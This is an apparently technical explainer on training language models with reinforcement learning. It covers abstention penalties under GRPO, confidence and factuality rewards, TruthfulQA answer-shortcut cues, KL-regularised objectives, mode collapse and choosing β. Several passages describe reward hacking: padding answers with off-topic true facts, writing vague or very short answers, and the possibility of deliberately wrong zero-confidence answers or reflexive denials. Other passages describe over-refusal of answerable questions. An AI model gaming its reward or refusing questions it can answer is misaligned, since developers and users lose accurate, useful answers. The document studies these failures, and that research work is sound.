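Under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, a larger penalty may not make a model more cautious, though in theory it should. GRPO scores each rollout against others for the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven rollouts in a group of eight abstain and one answers. The answer then scores +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Che and colleagues show that when answers are this rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, and the threshold returns to 0.5. This did not affect TruthRL, because its penalty was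 already 1.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found that the same division had spoiled earlier attempts to train one model that follows whatever threshold the prompt states. Removing it exposed the model to very large penalties at high thresholds, so they scaled down all the rewards for those thresholds, by more as training went on. Multiplying every reward for a question by the same positive number does not change the threshold.

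Their 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the prompt. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, the model could answer only about 5%, and its accuracy fell short of the target by 38 points on average. A threshold works only as well as the model can estimate its own chance of being right, and here the model was badly overconfident.

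Penalties can also make a model refuse questions it can answer. To avoid this, Che and colleagues make the model answer every question during training and report a confidence s. They score s as 1 − (Y − s)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, this score is highest when s equals the true probability of being right. The developer applies a confidence threshold for refusals only once the model is in use.

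A model could get full marks on this score by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting zero confidence, so the method adds a larger reward for being correct. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a small probe that read the model's internal state, so the result may not hold for confidence that a model states in words.

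### Rewards for long answers

In a long answer, the model can drop one doubtful detail and keep the rest. It can also raise its score by dropping useful details or changing the subject. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this in early experiments. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", their model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

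They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 7,000 synthetic questions, first by supervised fine-tuning on its own most accurate answers and then by reinforcement learning. Their full reward for a response with T claims, of which F have support, is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × [1 if a judge prefers the response to the original model's, otherwise 0].

The first term is the precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant. The researchers tested several combinations on six sets of questions. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o, as judge, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

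| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model in the third row is the best on facts alone, with the highest precision and far more supported claims than the original. But the judge preferred its answers only 37% of the time, because many of the extra facts were general statements that had little to do with the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose precision and relevance for their main model.

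The expected problem of very short answers did not appear, even with precision alone. The extra 1 in the formula may be part of the reason. It is there to avoid dividing by zero, but it also means that a response with one true claim earns 0.5, while a response with 20 true claims earns 0.95. All these results come from automatic judges, with no human check.

Chen, Asai and colleagues applied their whole-response reward to Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model that had already been through ordinary post-training. The share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the share of wrong short answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. On biographies, the model mostly cut false claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

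On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model abstained 55.2% of the time. Correct answers fell from about 20% of all questions to 18%, while wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. When told to give its best guess, the model was about as accurate as before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

Yet this reward gives 1 for "I don't know" as well as for a correct answer, so answering never has a higher expected reward than abstaining, however confident the model is. Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the penalty for KL divergence from the original model to keep the trained model answering, and they stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. In one comparison, with the KL coefficient β at 0.001, the model exploited the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

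They also trained the same model with VeriScore as the reward. False claims in long answers fell almost as far, to 40.6%, but the model drifted towards vague, trivially true statements. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the whole-response reward. Using a language model's rating of overall quality as the reward raised false claims to 65.4%.

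Other groups use the reward itself to keep models from leaving out facts or refusing too often. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores recall as well as precision, using a checklist of facts that an answer should contain, so omitting them lowers the reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that search for information, rewards refusal according to the question's difficulty. If the model's estimated chance of answering a question is p, the reward for refusing starts at 1 − p, which is 0.1 for an easy question with p = 0.9 and 0.9 for a hard one with p = 0.1. That reward then falls if the model refuses too often across the batch and rises if it refuses too rarely.

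Hedging is harder to score. A count of supported claims gives "He was born in autumn" the same credit as "He was born on 30 September", although the first is a safer claim. Sometimes the vaguer answer is better. Kalai and colleagues list hedging, leaving out details and asking a question in return among the legitimate ways to express uncertainty, but they concede that these don't fit properly into a division of answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know". That division also doesn't distinguish a slightly wrong date from dangerous medical advice.

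### TruthfulQA as a measure

Judging free-form answers to TruthfulQA takes human labor, so Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to do it. The fine-tuned model agreed with human verdicts on 90–96% of answers from models it had not seen. Two outside researchers disagreed with about 6–7% of the reference answers, though some of that disagreement was probably due to their own mistakes.

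Many developers use a cheaper multiple-choice version, which has a more serious weakness. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers had found ways to pick the right option without reading the question, for example by looking for the odd one out. Lin and colleagues responded in 2025 with a version that offers only two answers, one true and one false. Namjoo and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging words and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small language model that another group had fine-tuned on the answer options alone reached 83%.

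Negation was the most useful clue, because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often some form of "No, that does not happen". A scorer trained on such pairs could learn to reward denials, and a model trained against it could then raise its reward by denying things. Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 question pairs on which the six features are almost useless.

Cleaning the answers does not widen what the test covers. A model can learn to reject every misconception in the test and still make up facts outside it, such as a stranger's birthday.

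## Penalising the model's own text by reinforcement learning, and why a KL term is needed

A developer who has a scorer for toxicity or falsehood can use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. Most developers also penalise KL divergence from the base model. Without this penalty, a model would score highest by writing the highest-scoring text over and over. The penalty makes the best possible model a reweighted version of the base model, and a short formula gives its probabilities.

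### The training loop

With the KL term added, the cycle of sampling, scoring and reinforcing has four steps:

1. The current model πθ, which starts as a copy of the base model π0, writes a batch of rollouts.
2. The scorer gives each rollout x a reward r(x), such as the negative of its probability of being toxic.
3. The training program subtracts the KL term. It computes the probability of x under both models and replaces the reward with r′(x) = r(x) − β log[πθ(x)/π0(x)].
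4. The program adjusts the parameters θ. It raises the log probability of rollouts whose r′ is above the batch average and lowers it for those below, in proportion to the difference.

The third step can reverse the ranking of two rollouts. Suppose β is 0.1 and the rollouts have toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.05. The current model writes the first twice as often as the base model did, and the second half as often. Since log 2 is about 0.69, the first reward falls from −0.02 to −0.09 and the second rises from −0.05 to +0.02. The update therefore favours the slightly more toxic text, because the model's probabilities have already shifted towards the other one. The average log ratio over the model's own rollouts equals KL(πθ ‖ π0).

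The fourth step relies on an identity. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters for the fastest increase. The average reward is Σ πθ(x) r(x), and ∇πθ(x) equals πθ(x) ∇log πθ(x), so

∇E[r(x)] = E[r(x) ∇log πθ(x)].

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own texts, so we can estimate it from a batch of rollouts. This rule, known as REINFORCE, dates from 1992. It is useful here because the program never has to differentiate the scorer. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) explains that this would be impossible, because the scorer reads finished text and the model chooses its tokens by random draws.

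Subtracting the batch average reduces the noise in the updates. If the reward is minus the toxicity, it is never positive, and the raw rule would push down the probability of every rollout. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) shows that subtracting the expected reward leaves the expected update unchanged, because ∇log πθ(x) averages to zero over the model's own texts. The third step can ignore the dependence of r′ on θ for the same reason, because the extra term it adds to the full gradient, −β E[∇log πθ(x)], is also zero.

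The rollouts come from the current model, so the penalty falls on faults the model still has. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, an online post based on the 2022 paper with nearly the same title, gives the example of a model that learns early on to stop cursing. Its later rollouts contain few curses, so training concentrates on subtler kinds of toxicity.

### Collapse under pure reward

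Without the KL term, the objective is the average reward:

J(π) = E[r(x)] = Σ π(x) r(x).

J is an average of rewards, so it cannot exceed M, the highest reward that any text receives. It equals M only when the model gives zero probability to every text with a lower reward. If one text has the highest reward, the optimal model writes that text every time. If several texts tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal, and so is writing only one of them.

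Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse, and they stress that a better reward or better exploration would not prevent it. Suppose the scorer always matched human judgement and training sampled evenly from all possible texts. If "Thank you, that was helpful" scored −0.00010 and every other text scored −0.00011 or lower, the optimal model would still write only that sentence.

When the scorer only accepts or rejects text, different models often earn the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that a model that only ever produces one acceptable sentence earns the same full reward as one that keeps all the base model's variety among acceptable sentences. The objective does not favour the more varied model.

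In practice, the model's text tends to lose its variety during training. The post shows samples from an experiment by Khalifa and others, in which a text received a reward of 1 if it contained the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many sentences contain the word, and repeating it did not increase the reward. The trained model nevertheless produced very similar texts that mentioned Paris as often as possible.

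Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the loss of variety to the way gradient updates work. They consider a model that holds one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible output and turns these numbers into probabilities. Under gradient ascent, an output's logit changes at the rate

probability × (its reward − the average reward).

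If two outputs have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 and equal rewards that are 0.5 above the average, their logits rise at rates of 0.20 and 0.15. The gap between their probabilities therefore grows, and the more likely output's higher probability then widens it further.

The drift between tied outputs slows down as the bad outputs disappear, because the average reward approaches the reward of the tied outputs and the difference in the formula shrinks towards zero. Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is an inevitable consequence of the objective and proceeds exponentially is therefore too strong for tied outputs. The drift also depends on the update rule. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) study an idealised update that balances higher reward against the size of the change in the distribution. They prove that it multiplies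 the probabilities of equally rewarded texts by the same factor, so a ratio of 4 to 3 would not change.

Real training also has sampling noise, and Huang and colleagues show that this noise alone can reduce variety. In their simplest case, a model repeatedly trains on samples of its own text, all with the same reward. The expected change in the parameters is zero at every step, but the expected entropy still falls if entropy varies with the parameters in a certain way.

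For example, suppose a model writes each of two equally good texts half the time, and each round of training sets their probabilities to their frequencies in ten new samples. At the start, two random outputs differ 50% of the time. After ten rounds, they differ only 17% of the time on average, because chance imbalances carry over to the next round and a text that drops out never returns. Real updates are much smaller, but there are many of them.

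### The KL-regularised objective and its target

Adding the KL term gives the objective

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π0).

To find its optimum, write both parts as one sum over texts:

J(π) = Σ π(x) { r(x) − β log[π(x)/π0(x)] }.

Take out a factor of −β:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) { log[π(x)/π0(x)] − r(x)/β }.

Since r(x)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log { π(x) / [π0(x) exp(r(x)/β)] }.

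The expression in square brackets is a positive weight for each text. These weights do not generally add up to 1, so call their sum Z and divide by it to get a probability distribution:

Z = Σ π0(x) exp(r(x)/β),  π\*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Now replace the square bracket with Z π\*(x). The sum splits into a KL divergence and a constant:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log[π(x)/π\*(x)] + β log Z = β [log Z − KL(π ‖ π\*)].

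Since Z does not depend on π, J is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π = π\*. J's maximum value is β log Z. The derivation only requires rewards to have an upper limit, so that Z is finite.

The KL penalty in the objective measures the model's distance from the base model, while the divergence in the last line measures its distance from the target, π\*. If the network cannot represent π\* exactly, maximising J finds the model with the lowest KL(π ‖ π\*) among those it can represent. This is the reverse KL divergence, which penalises a model only slightly for leaving out part of the target.

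### An example with four texts

Suppose a base model has only four possible replies to a forum post. The table gives their rewards, their base probabilities and the target distribution at three strengths of the penalty.

| Reply | Reward | Base model | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.25 | Target, β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 0 | 0.4 | 0.514 | 0.568 | 0.571 |
| Polite disagreement | 0 | 0.3 | 0.385 | 0.426 | 0.429 |
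| Snide remark | −1 | 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Insult | −3 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0 |

At β = 1, the four weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 × e⁻¹ = 0.074 and 0.1 × e⁻³ = 0.005. Their sum Z is 0.779, and dividing each weight by Z gives the fourth column. At β = 0.25, the exponents are four times as large, so the snide remark's weight is divided by e⁴, or about 55, while the polite replies keep their original weights.

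The two polite replies stay in the ratio 4 to 3 throughout, because they have the same reward. This preserves the base model's variety, but also any fault that the scorer cannot detect. If a toxicity classifier gives the same score to a superstition and its correction, the target keeps them in the proportions the base model learned from the web.

The last column is the filtered model, the base model conditioned on its output being acceptable. Dymetman proves that this distribution has the lowest KL divergence from the base model among all distributions that never produce an unacceptable text. The target approaches it as β approaches zero only because the acceptable replies here have equal scores. If polite disagreement scored −0.01 instead of 0, its share at β = 1 would fall only from 0.385 to 0.383. But as β approached zero, its share would fall to zero, and the target would again be a single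 best text. Exact ties are rare with a continuous score such as Detoxify's, so a very small β brings back the problem that the KL term is meant to solve.

The value of J shows how the objective ranks different models:

| Model | Average reward | KL from base model | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.5 | 0 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| Always writes "Thanks" | 0 | 0.916 | −0.916 | −0.229 |
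| Filtered model | 0 | 0.357 | −0.357 | −0.089 |
| Target for that β | depends on β | depends on β | −0.250 | −0.088 |

At β = 1, the collapsed model does worse than the base model, despite its perfect reward. At β = 0.25, it does better than the base model but still worse than the filtered one. The gap between the collapsed and filtered models is 0.56β. Because this gap shrinks as β does, a real model can collapse despite a KL term.

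*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in a theoretical study of models that learn to plan paths. The variety of outputs keeps falling during training unless a KL term is added, which preserves some variety but reduces accuracy on the training tasks. The loss of accuracy is worth accepting if the base model is already fairly capable, but if the base model is weak, the KL term may hold learning back.

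### Estimating the KL term from rollouts

Computing KL(πθ ‖ π0) exactly would require summing over every possible text, so training programs estimate it from the rollouts. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that some common ways of estimating it change what the model learns.

The simplest estimate is the log ratio used in the loop above. A popular alternative is to compute ρ − 1 − log ρ for each token, where ρ = π0/πθ. Both estimates have the correct average, and the second usually varies less from sample to sample. A program can subtract either estimate from the reward, where it counts as a constant, or add it to the loss, which the software differentiates directly.

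| Estimate | Where it goes | Correct gradient on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| Log ratio | Loss | No | Unstable |
| ρ − 1 − log ρ | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| ρ − 1 − log ρ | Loss | No | Stable |

In the second row, the software differentiates log πθ(x), and that gradient averages to zero over the model's own texts. The term therefore adds noise without holding the model near π0. In the fourth row, the gradient is that of the forward divergence, KL(π0 ‖ πθ), for each next token. Training is stable, but its optimum is no longer exactly the π\* derived above. GRPO, mentioned earlier in connection with rewards for abstaining, uses this version.

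Shah and colleagues tested all four on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using mathematics problems. The version with the correct gradient gave the best results on mathematics and on science questions from outside the training data. They did not test toxicity rewards. They note that none of the four gives a correct gradient when the rollouts come from an older copy of the model, which is common in large training runs.

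### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret π\* as the result of Bayesian inference, the rule for updating a belief when evidence arrives. The rule multiplies a prior probability by the probability of the evidence and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here the prior is the base model, π0(x), and the evidence is that the text is acceptable. If all rewards are zero or negative, exp(r(x)) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that x is acceptable. Bayes' rule then gives

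P(x | acceptable) = π0(x) exp(r(x)) / Z,

which is the target at β = 1. The constant Z also acquires a meaning, as the probability that a random text from the base model is acceptable.

In the four-text example, the replies have acceptance probabilities of 1, 1, 0.37 and 0.05. A developer could draw replies from the base model and keep each one with that probability. About 78% would be kept, which is the value of Z, and the kept replies would follow the target distribution exactly. With β = 0.25, the acceptance probabilities are raised to the fourth power, which is equivalent to requiring each reply to pass the original random test four times independently.

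This reading is literal only when the reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it doesn't apply literally to a reward equal to minus Detoxify's toxicity probability. At β = 1, a text with a toxicity probability of 1 has a reward of −1 and so an "acceptance probability" of 0.37. That acceptance probability would be zero if the reward were the logarithm of the probability that the text is not toxic. With the Detoxify reward, the exponential is one way of turning scores into weights, and β controls how strongly toxic text is down-weighted.

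In the Bayesian view, J at β = 1 is a variational lower bound on log Z, the log probability that a text from the base model is acceptable. By the identity derived earlier, J(π) equals log Z minus KL(π ‖ π\*), so it falls short of log Z by exactly the divergence from the target. In the example, log Z is −0.250 and the base model has a J of −0.500, so its divergence from the target is 0.250. Statisticians use such bounds when they cannot compute a posterior directly and look instead for the closest distribution within a manageable family. KL-regularised reinforcement learning does the same with the family of distributions that a neural network can represent.

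Korbak, Perez and Buckley see the main benefit as separating the choice of what distribution the model should have from the choice of how to approximate it. A model may perform badly because the developer chose a poor target or because training failed to reach a good one, and these failures need different remedies. A developer can also approximate the same target in several ways. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, whereas discarding unacceptable samples leaves them unchanged but requires more computation per answer. If 70% of a base model's texts are acceptable, discarding the rest takes about 1.4 attempts per answer on average, but if only 1% are, it takes 100.

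The exponential form is only one possible target. For a chatbot that must never curse, Korbak, Perez and Buckley suggest

π\*(x) = π0(x) b(x) / Z,

where b(x) is either 0 or 1. Their paper sets b to 1 for texts that contain a curse, and Korbak's thesis repeats this, but that definition would produce a model that curses every time. For a model that never curses, b has to be 1 for texts without a curse and 0 for the rest.

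With that correction, π\* is the filtered model. It cannot replace the target in the identity for J, because KL(π ‖ π\*) is infinite if π gives any probability to a text that contains cursing, and language models normally give every text some probability. Reinforcement learning therefore has to approach the filtered model by using a small positive β. Methods that use the forward divergence can use the filtered model directly as their target.

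Other targets specify how often a feature should appear. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues describe one in which every text is about science and half mention a woman. They multiply the base probability by exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x)), where each φ is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if not, and adjust the λs until the features appear at the specified rates. This addresses social bias that appears only across many outputs, which a fixed reward for each text handles badly.

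### Is reinforcement learning the wrong framework?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley go further and argue that reinforcement learning is not an adequate framework for this kind of training. They say that a model degenerates if it is trained to maximise reward without also minimising a KL divergence, but that minimising a KL divergence works well even without reinforcement learning. They infer that KL-regularised reinforcement learning works because it minimises the divergence. In their view, "reinforcement learning" is just another way to describe minimising that divergence, and the description happens to be correct for one particular choice of reward.

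Experiments by Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues support both halves of the argument, though only on GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. In six tasks, the model had to produce texts with some feature, such as a positive tone or the word "amazing", which appeared in about one in 10,000 of the base model's texts. With plain REINFORCE, the model quickly learned to include the feature but moved far from the base model, and its texts became repetitive and similar to one another. Adding a KL penalty limited this drift, but diversity still fell and training was very unstable. A third method, which minimised the forward KL divergence from an explicit target distribution, kept the model closest to the base model and preserved its diversity.

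However, reinforcement-learning techniques can be useful even if reinforcement learning is the wrong way to describe the goal. The third method estimates its gradient from sampled texts, much as REINFORCE does, and Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues improved it by subtracting an average, as in the fourth step of the loop. In the "amazing" task with batches of 256 texts, half of the improved version's outputs contained the word after a million samples. Without the subtraction, the method never reached that level.

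The mathematics does not settle the question either, because the identity for J can be read as maximising a reward or as approaching a target. In the first reading, the reward is r′. Korbak objects in his thesis that r′ is not a standard reward, because it depends on the model and changes during training. The more often the model writes a text, the lower that text's reward. But the extra term that this dependence adds to the gradient vanishes, so ordinary algorithms can maximise r′ without modification. The Bayesian reading does add a reason for choosing the KL penalty, which the reward description assumes.

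Plain reinforcement learning also has a kind of target. Huang and colleagues show that with accept-or-reject rewards, its update for each prompt points in the same direction as an update that minimises the forward divergence from the current model's own acceptable texts. This target moves as the model changes, so variety lost in one step is missing from the next target. The KL term ties the target to a fixed base model. Whether the target moves or stays fixed explains the experimental results better than whether the method uses rewards or divergences.

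Mukobi and colleagues accept the Bayesian reading but point out that it gives an objective without a way to optimise it, so developers still need reinforcement-learning algorithms, which can be unstable. They instead had the language model write several answers to a prompt, used a reward model to pick the best, and trained the language model on that answer by supervised learning with a KL penalty. In 100 runs with various settings on 7-billion-parameter models, reward rose in 85% of the runs with this method. With reinforcement learning, reward rose in 15% of the runs and 37% diverged. Such a low success rate suggests that many of the reinforcement-learning settings were poor, so the comparison is better evidence of how easy the methods are to use than of the best results they can achieve.

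Commenters on the online post disagreed about whether collapse is always bad. One argued that a model should often converge on a single output, because the best action is not random. In this commenter's view, a developer who wants ten different answers should use a reward that measures variety, and keeping the model close to web text is a "hack". Another objected that people may never be able to judge reliably whether a model is telling the truth, and that in that case keeping the model close to human text limits how far training can exploit their mistakes.

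Korbak replied that the answer depends on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution of texts. For a factual question, a model that always gives the one correct answer has lost nothing of value. But a penalty for insults does not indicate which of the countless polite texts is best, so the probabilities the base model gives them are a reasonable default. Korbak, Perez and Buckley note that a full distribution is useful even when only one answer is right, for example as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

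Some developers leave out the KL term. Another commenter expected that if training changes the model only slightly, any method that raises reward while limiting the change can work. Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm, already limits the size of each update. Dymetman mentions recent work on long mathematical reasoning that drops the KL penalty as needlessly conservative. Limiting each update slows the model's departure from the base model but does not give it a fixed target.

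Korbak, Perez and Buckley also list results that their account does not explain. In experiments by Bai and others, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model throughout training. The formula for π\* predicts this close to the base model, where the gain in reward is about √(2V × KL), with V the variance of the reward among the base model's texts, but it does not explain why training follows the same curve much further from the base model. They also concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on practical settings, such as the value of β.

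## Setting the strength of the penalty and recognising collapse

The coefficient β controls how far a model moves from the base model to gain reward, but a value such as 0.1 is hard to interpret by itself. Dymetman suggests first choosing the share μ of outputs that should be acceptable, which is more meaningful, and then calculating β from it.

### Choosing β from a target rate

Suppose every acceptable text has a reward of 1 and every other text a reward of 0. Let A be the share of the base model's texts that are acceptable. The target distribution derived in the previous section multiplies the probability of each acceptable text by exp(1/β) and then rescales. The odds of getting an acceptable text therefore rise by the same factor:

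μ/(1 − μ) = exp(1/β) × A/(1 − A).

Taking logarithms gives the β for any desired rate:

1/β = log[μ/(1 − μ)] + log[(1 − A)/A].

A base model that produces acceptable text 10% of the time needs a β of 0.23 to reach 90%, and one that does so half the time needs 0.45. A base model already at 90% needs no change, so its β is infinite. The same β can therefore have very different effects on two base models. A developer can estimate A by running the checker on a batch of the base model's texts.

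The two shares also determine how far the target lies from the base model:

KL(π\* ‖ π0) = μ log(μ/A) + (1 − μ) log[(1 − μ)/(1 − A)].

No distribution with the same share of acceptable texts has a lower divergence from the base model. As this share, μ, approaches 1, the minimum divergence rises towards −log A, the divergence of the filtered model.

If a base model's texts are clean 95% of the time and a developer wants 99.9%, the odds have to rise from 19 to 999, a factor of 52.6. The logarithm of that factor is 3.96, so β is about 0.25. The KL divergence from the base model is then 0.0502 − 0.0039 = 0.0463 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), and its ceiling is −log 0.95 = 0.0513. The table compares this with other cases.

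| Acceptable in base model | Acceptable in target | β | KL cost (nats) | Ceiling (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 0.61 | 0.025 | 0.051 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 0.25 | 0.046 | 0.051 |
| 95% | 99.99% | 0.16 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.14 | 0.685 | 0.693 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.11 | 2.292 | 2.303 |

A divergence of 0.046 nats is very small. The target makes each clean text about 5% more likely than before and each offensive text 50 times less likely, while texts within each group keep their relative probabilities. By contrast, if only one text in 10,000 is acceptable, as in the "amazing" task described earlier, the ceiling is 9.2 nats.

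The formula suggests that removing rare bad text need hardly change the ideal distribution, though this is an inference, not a finding from toxicity experiments. If this is right, a large loss of fluency or variety after detoxification has another cause. Training may have fitted the target badly, the score may be faulty, or the penalty may cover too much. For example, the strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues tried kept only 22% of documents. A rule that accepted 22% of a model's texts would have a ceiling of 1.5 nats, about 30 times the ceiling here.

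The calculation is less accurate in practice because the share A varies between prompts, while β is usually the same for all of them. Suppose a tenth of prompts look like the start of a quarrel and lead to clean text only half the time, while the rest always lead to clean text. The average is still 95%, but a β of 0.25 raises the share of clean text for the quarrelsome prompts only to 98.1%, so 0.19% of all texts would be offensive, nearly twice the planned 0.1%. Checking such a low rate also takes many samples. At a rate of 0.1%, a batch of 10,000 texts would contain about ten offensive ones, give or take three.

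For a graded score such as Detoxify's, no short formula relates β, the average reward and the KL divergence, though any one of them still determines the other two. A developer can estimate the effect of a given β by sampling texts from the base model and weighting each by exp(r/β), where r is the text's reward.

### When the network cannot represent the target

Models often collapse even with a KL term, although the target keeps the base model's variety. Dymetman attributes this mainly to misspecification, meaning that the network cannot represent the target distribution. To follow the filtered model exactly, a network would have to compute, at each token, how likely every possible continuation is to end up acceptable. For some simple rules, no standard language model can do this. Producing the same acceptable text every time is far easier, since the network only has to learn one token for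 each position.

The objective J ranks two models π and π′ according to

J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β [KL(π′ ‖ π0) − KL(π ‖ π0)].

As β shrinks, the share of acceptable text increasingly determines which model has the higher J. Dymetman gives an example with five possible texts, three of them acceptable. One model is 93% acceptable and keeps the base model's proportions among the acceptable texts. Another is 98% acceptable but writes the same text 88% of the time. Their divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the second model has the higher J whenever β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. The filtered model would have a higher J than both at a small enough β, but training cannot produce it if the network cannot represent it.

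Dymetman then tested the argument on a model small enough to compute exactly. The vocabulary has three tokens and every text is three tokens long, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence is acceptable if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine of the sequences and about 35% of the base model's output. The trained model is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before, so it cannot use the first token when it chooses the third.

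| 1/β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000: 37%, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000: 97% |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000: 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

At 1/β = 5, three sequences hold 97% of the probability. A bigram model can produce these three reliably by copying the previous token. At 1/β = 10, a single sequence dominates. The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives about 49% of its probability to the other six acceptable sequences, which the trained model almost never produces.

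A bigram model can get closer to the filtered model than this. Dymetman also fitted one by minimising the forward divergence, KL(filtered ‖ model). It kept far more of the filtered model's variety, but only 39% of its output was acceptable, barely more than the base model's 35%. That would be too small an improvement for a developer trying to remove offensive text.

Collapse also occurred at small β when Dymetman used a model that could represent the target exactly, so misspecification does not fully explain it. Early in training, the strong push towards acceptability drove the model towards a single sequence before it could get near the optimum. Starting from a model trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

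The gradients help explain why a model has trouble recovering from collapse. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives them for a model with one adjustable number per output. Under the forward divergence, the push on an output is its target probability minus its current one. Under the reverse divergence, which KL-regularised reinforcement learning minimises, the push has the output's current probability as a factor. Suppose the target gives two texts 70% and 30%, and the model has drifted to 99.9% and 0.1%. The push to restore the second text is 0.299 under the forward divergence but only 0.006 under the reverse.

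### When the target itself lacks variety

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, locate the problem in the target. They argue that with common settings even a perfectly trained model would lack variety. Their argument starts from the ratio of two texts' probabilities in the target:

π\*(x)/π\*(y) = [π0(x)/π0(y)] × exp([r(x) − r(y)]/β).

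If β is 0.001, which they describe as a common value, a difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the ratio by about 10⁴³. If a classifier gives two polite replies toxicity scores of 0.001 and 0.011, a difference no reader would notice, the target favours the first by an extra 4% at β = 0.25 and by an extra factor of 22,000 at β = 0.001. Giving the same reward to every text that scores below some threshold removes this effect.

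When two correct answers earn equal rewards, the target keeps the base model's ratio between them, even if one is 15 times as likely as the other. The disagreement over such targets is partly about what diversity means. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution diverse only if every high-reward text has a high probability, so they regard this target as collapsed. Dymetman sees keeping the base model's proportions as the purpose of the KL term.

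For offensive text, keeping the base model's proportions among acceptable strings seems better than making them all equally likely. A toxicity classifier would probably accept a random string of letters as readily as a good sentence, so equal proportions would produce mostly nonsense.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, to print either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both, using several values of β and several random seeds. All but one of the runs with ordinary rewards ended up printing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The target would keep the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it cannot fully explain this result, and the training process must have contributed.

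The two accounts also disagree about how flexible large language models are. GX-Chen and colleagues treat them as flexible enough to come close to the target whichever direction of the divergence is minimised, which would make the choice of direction matter much less. Dymetman argues that they are not. His bigram experiment shows what happens if he is right, but it cannot show how far a network with billions of parameters falls short of the target.

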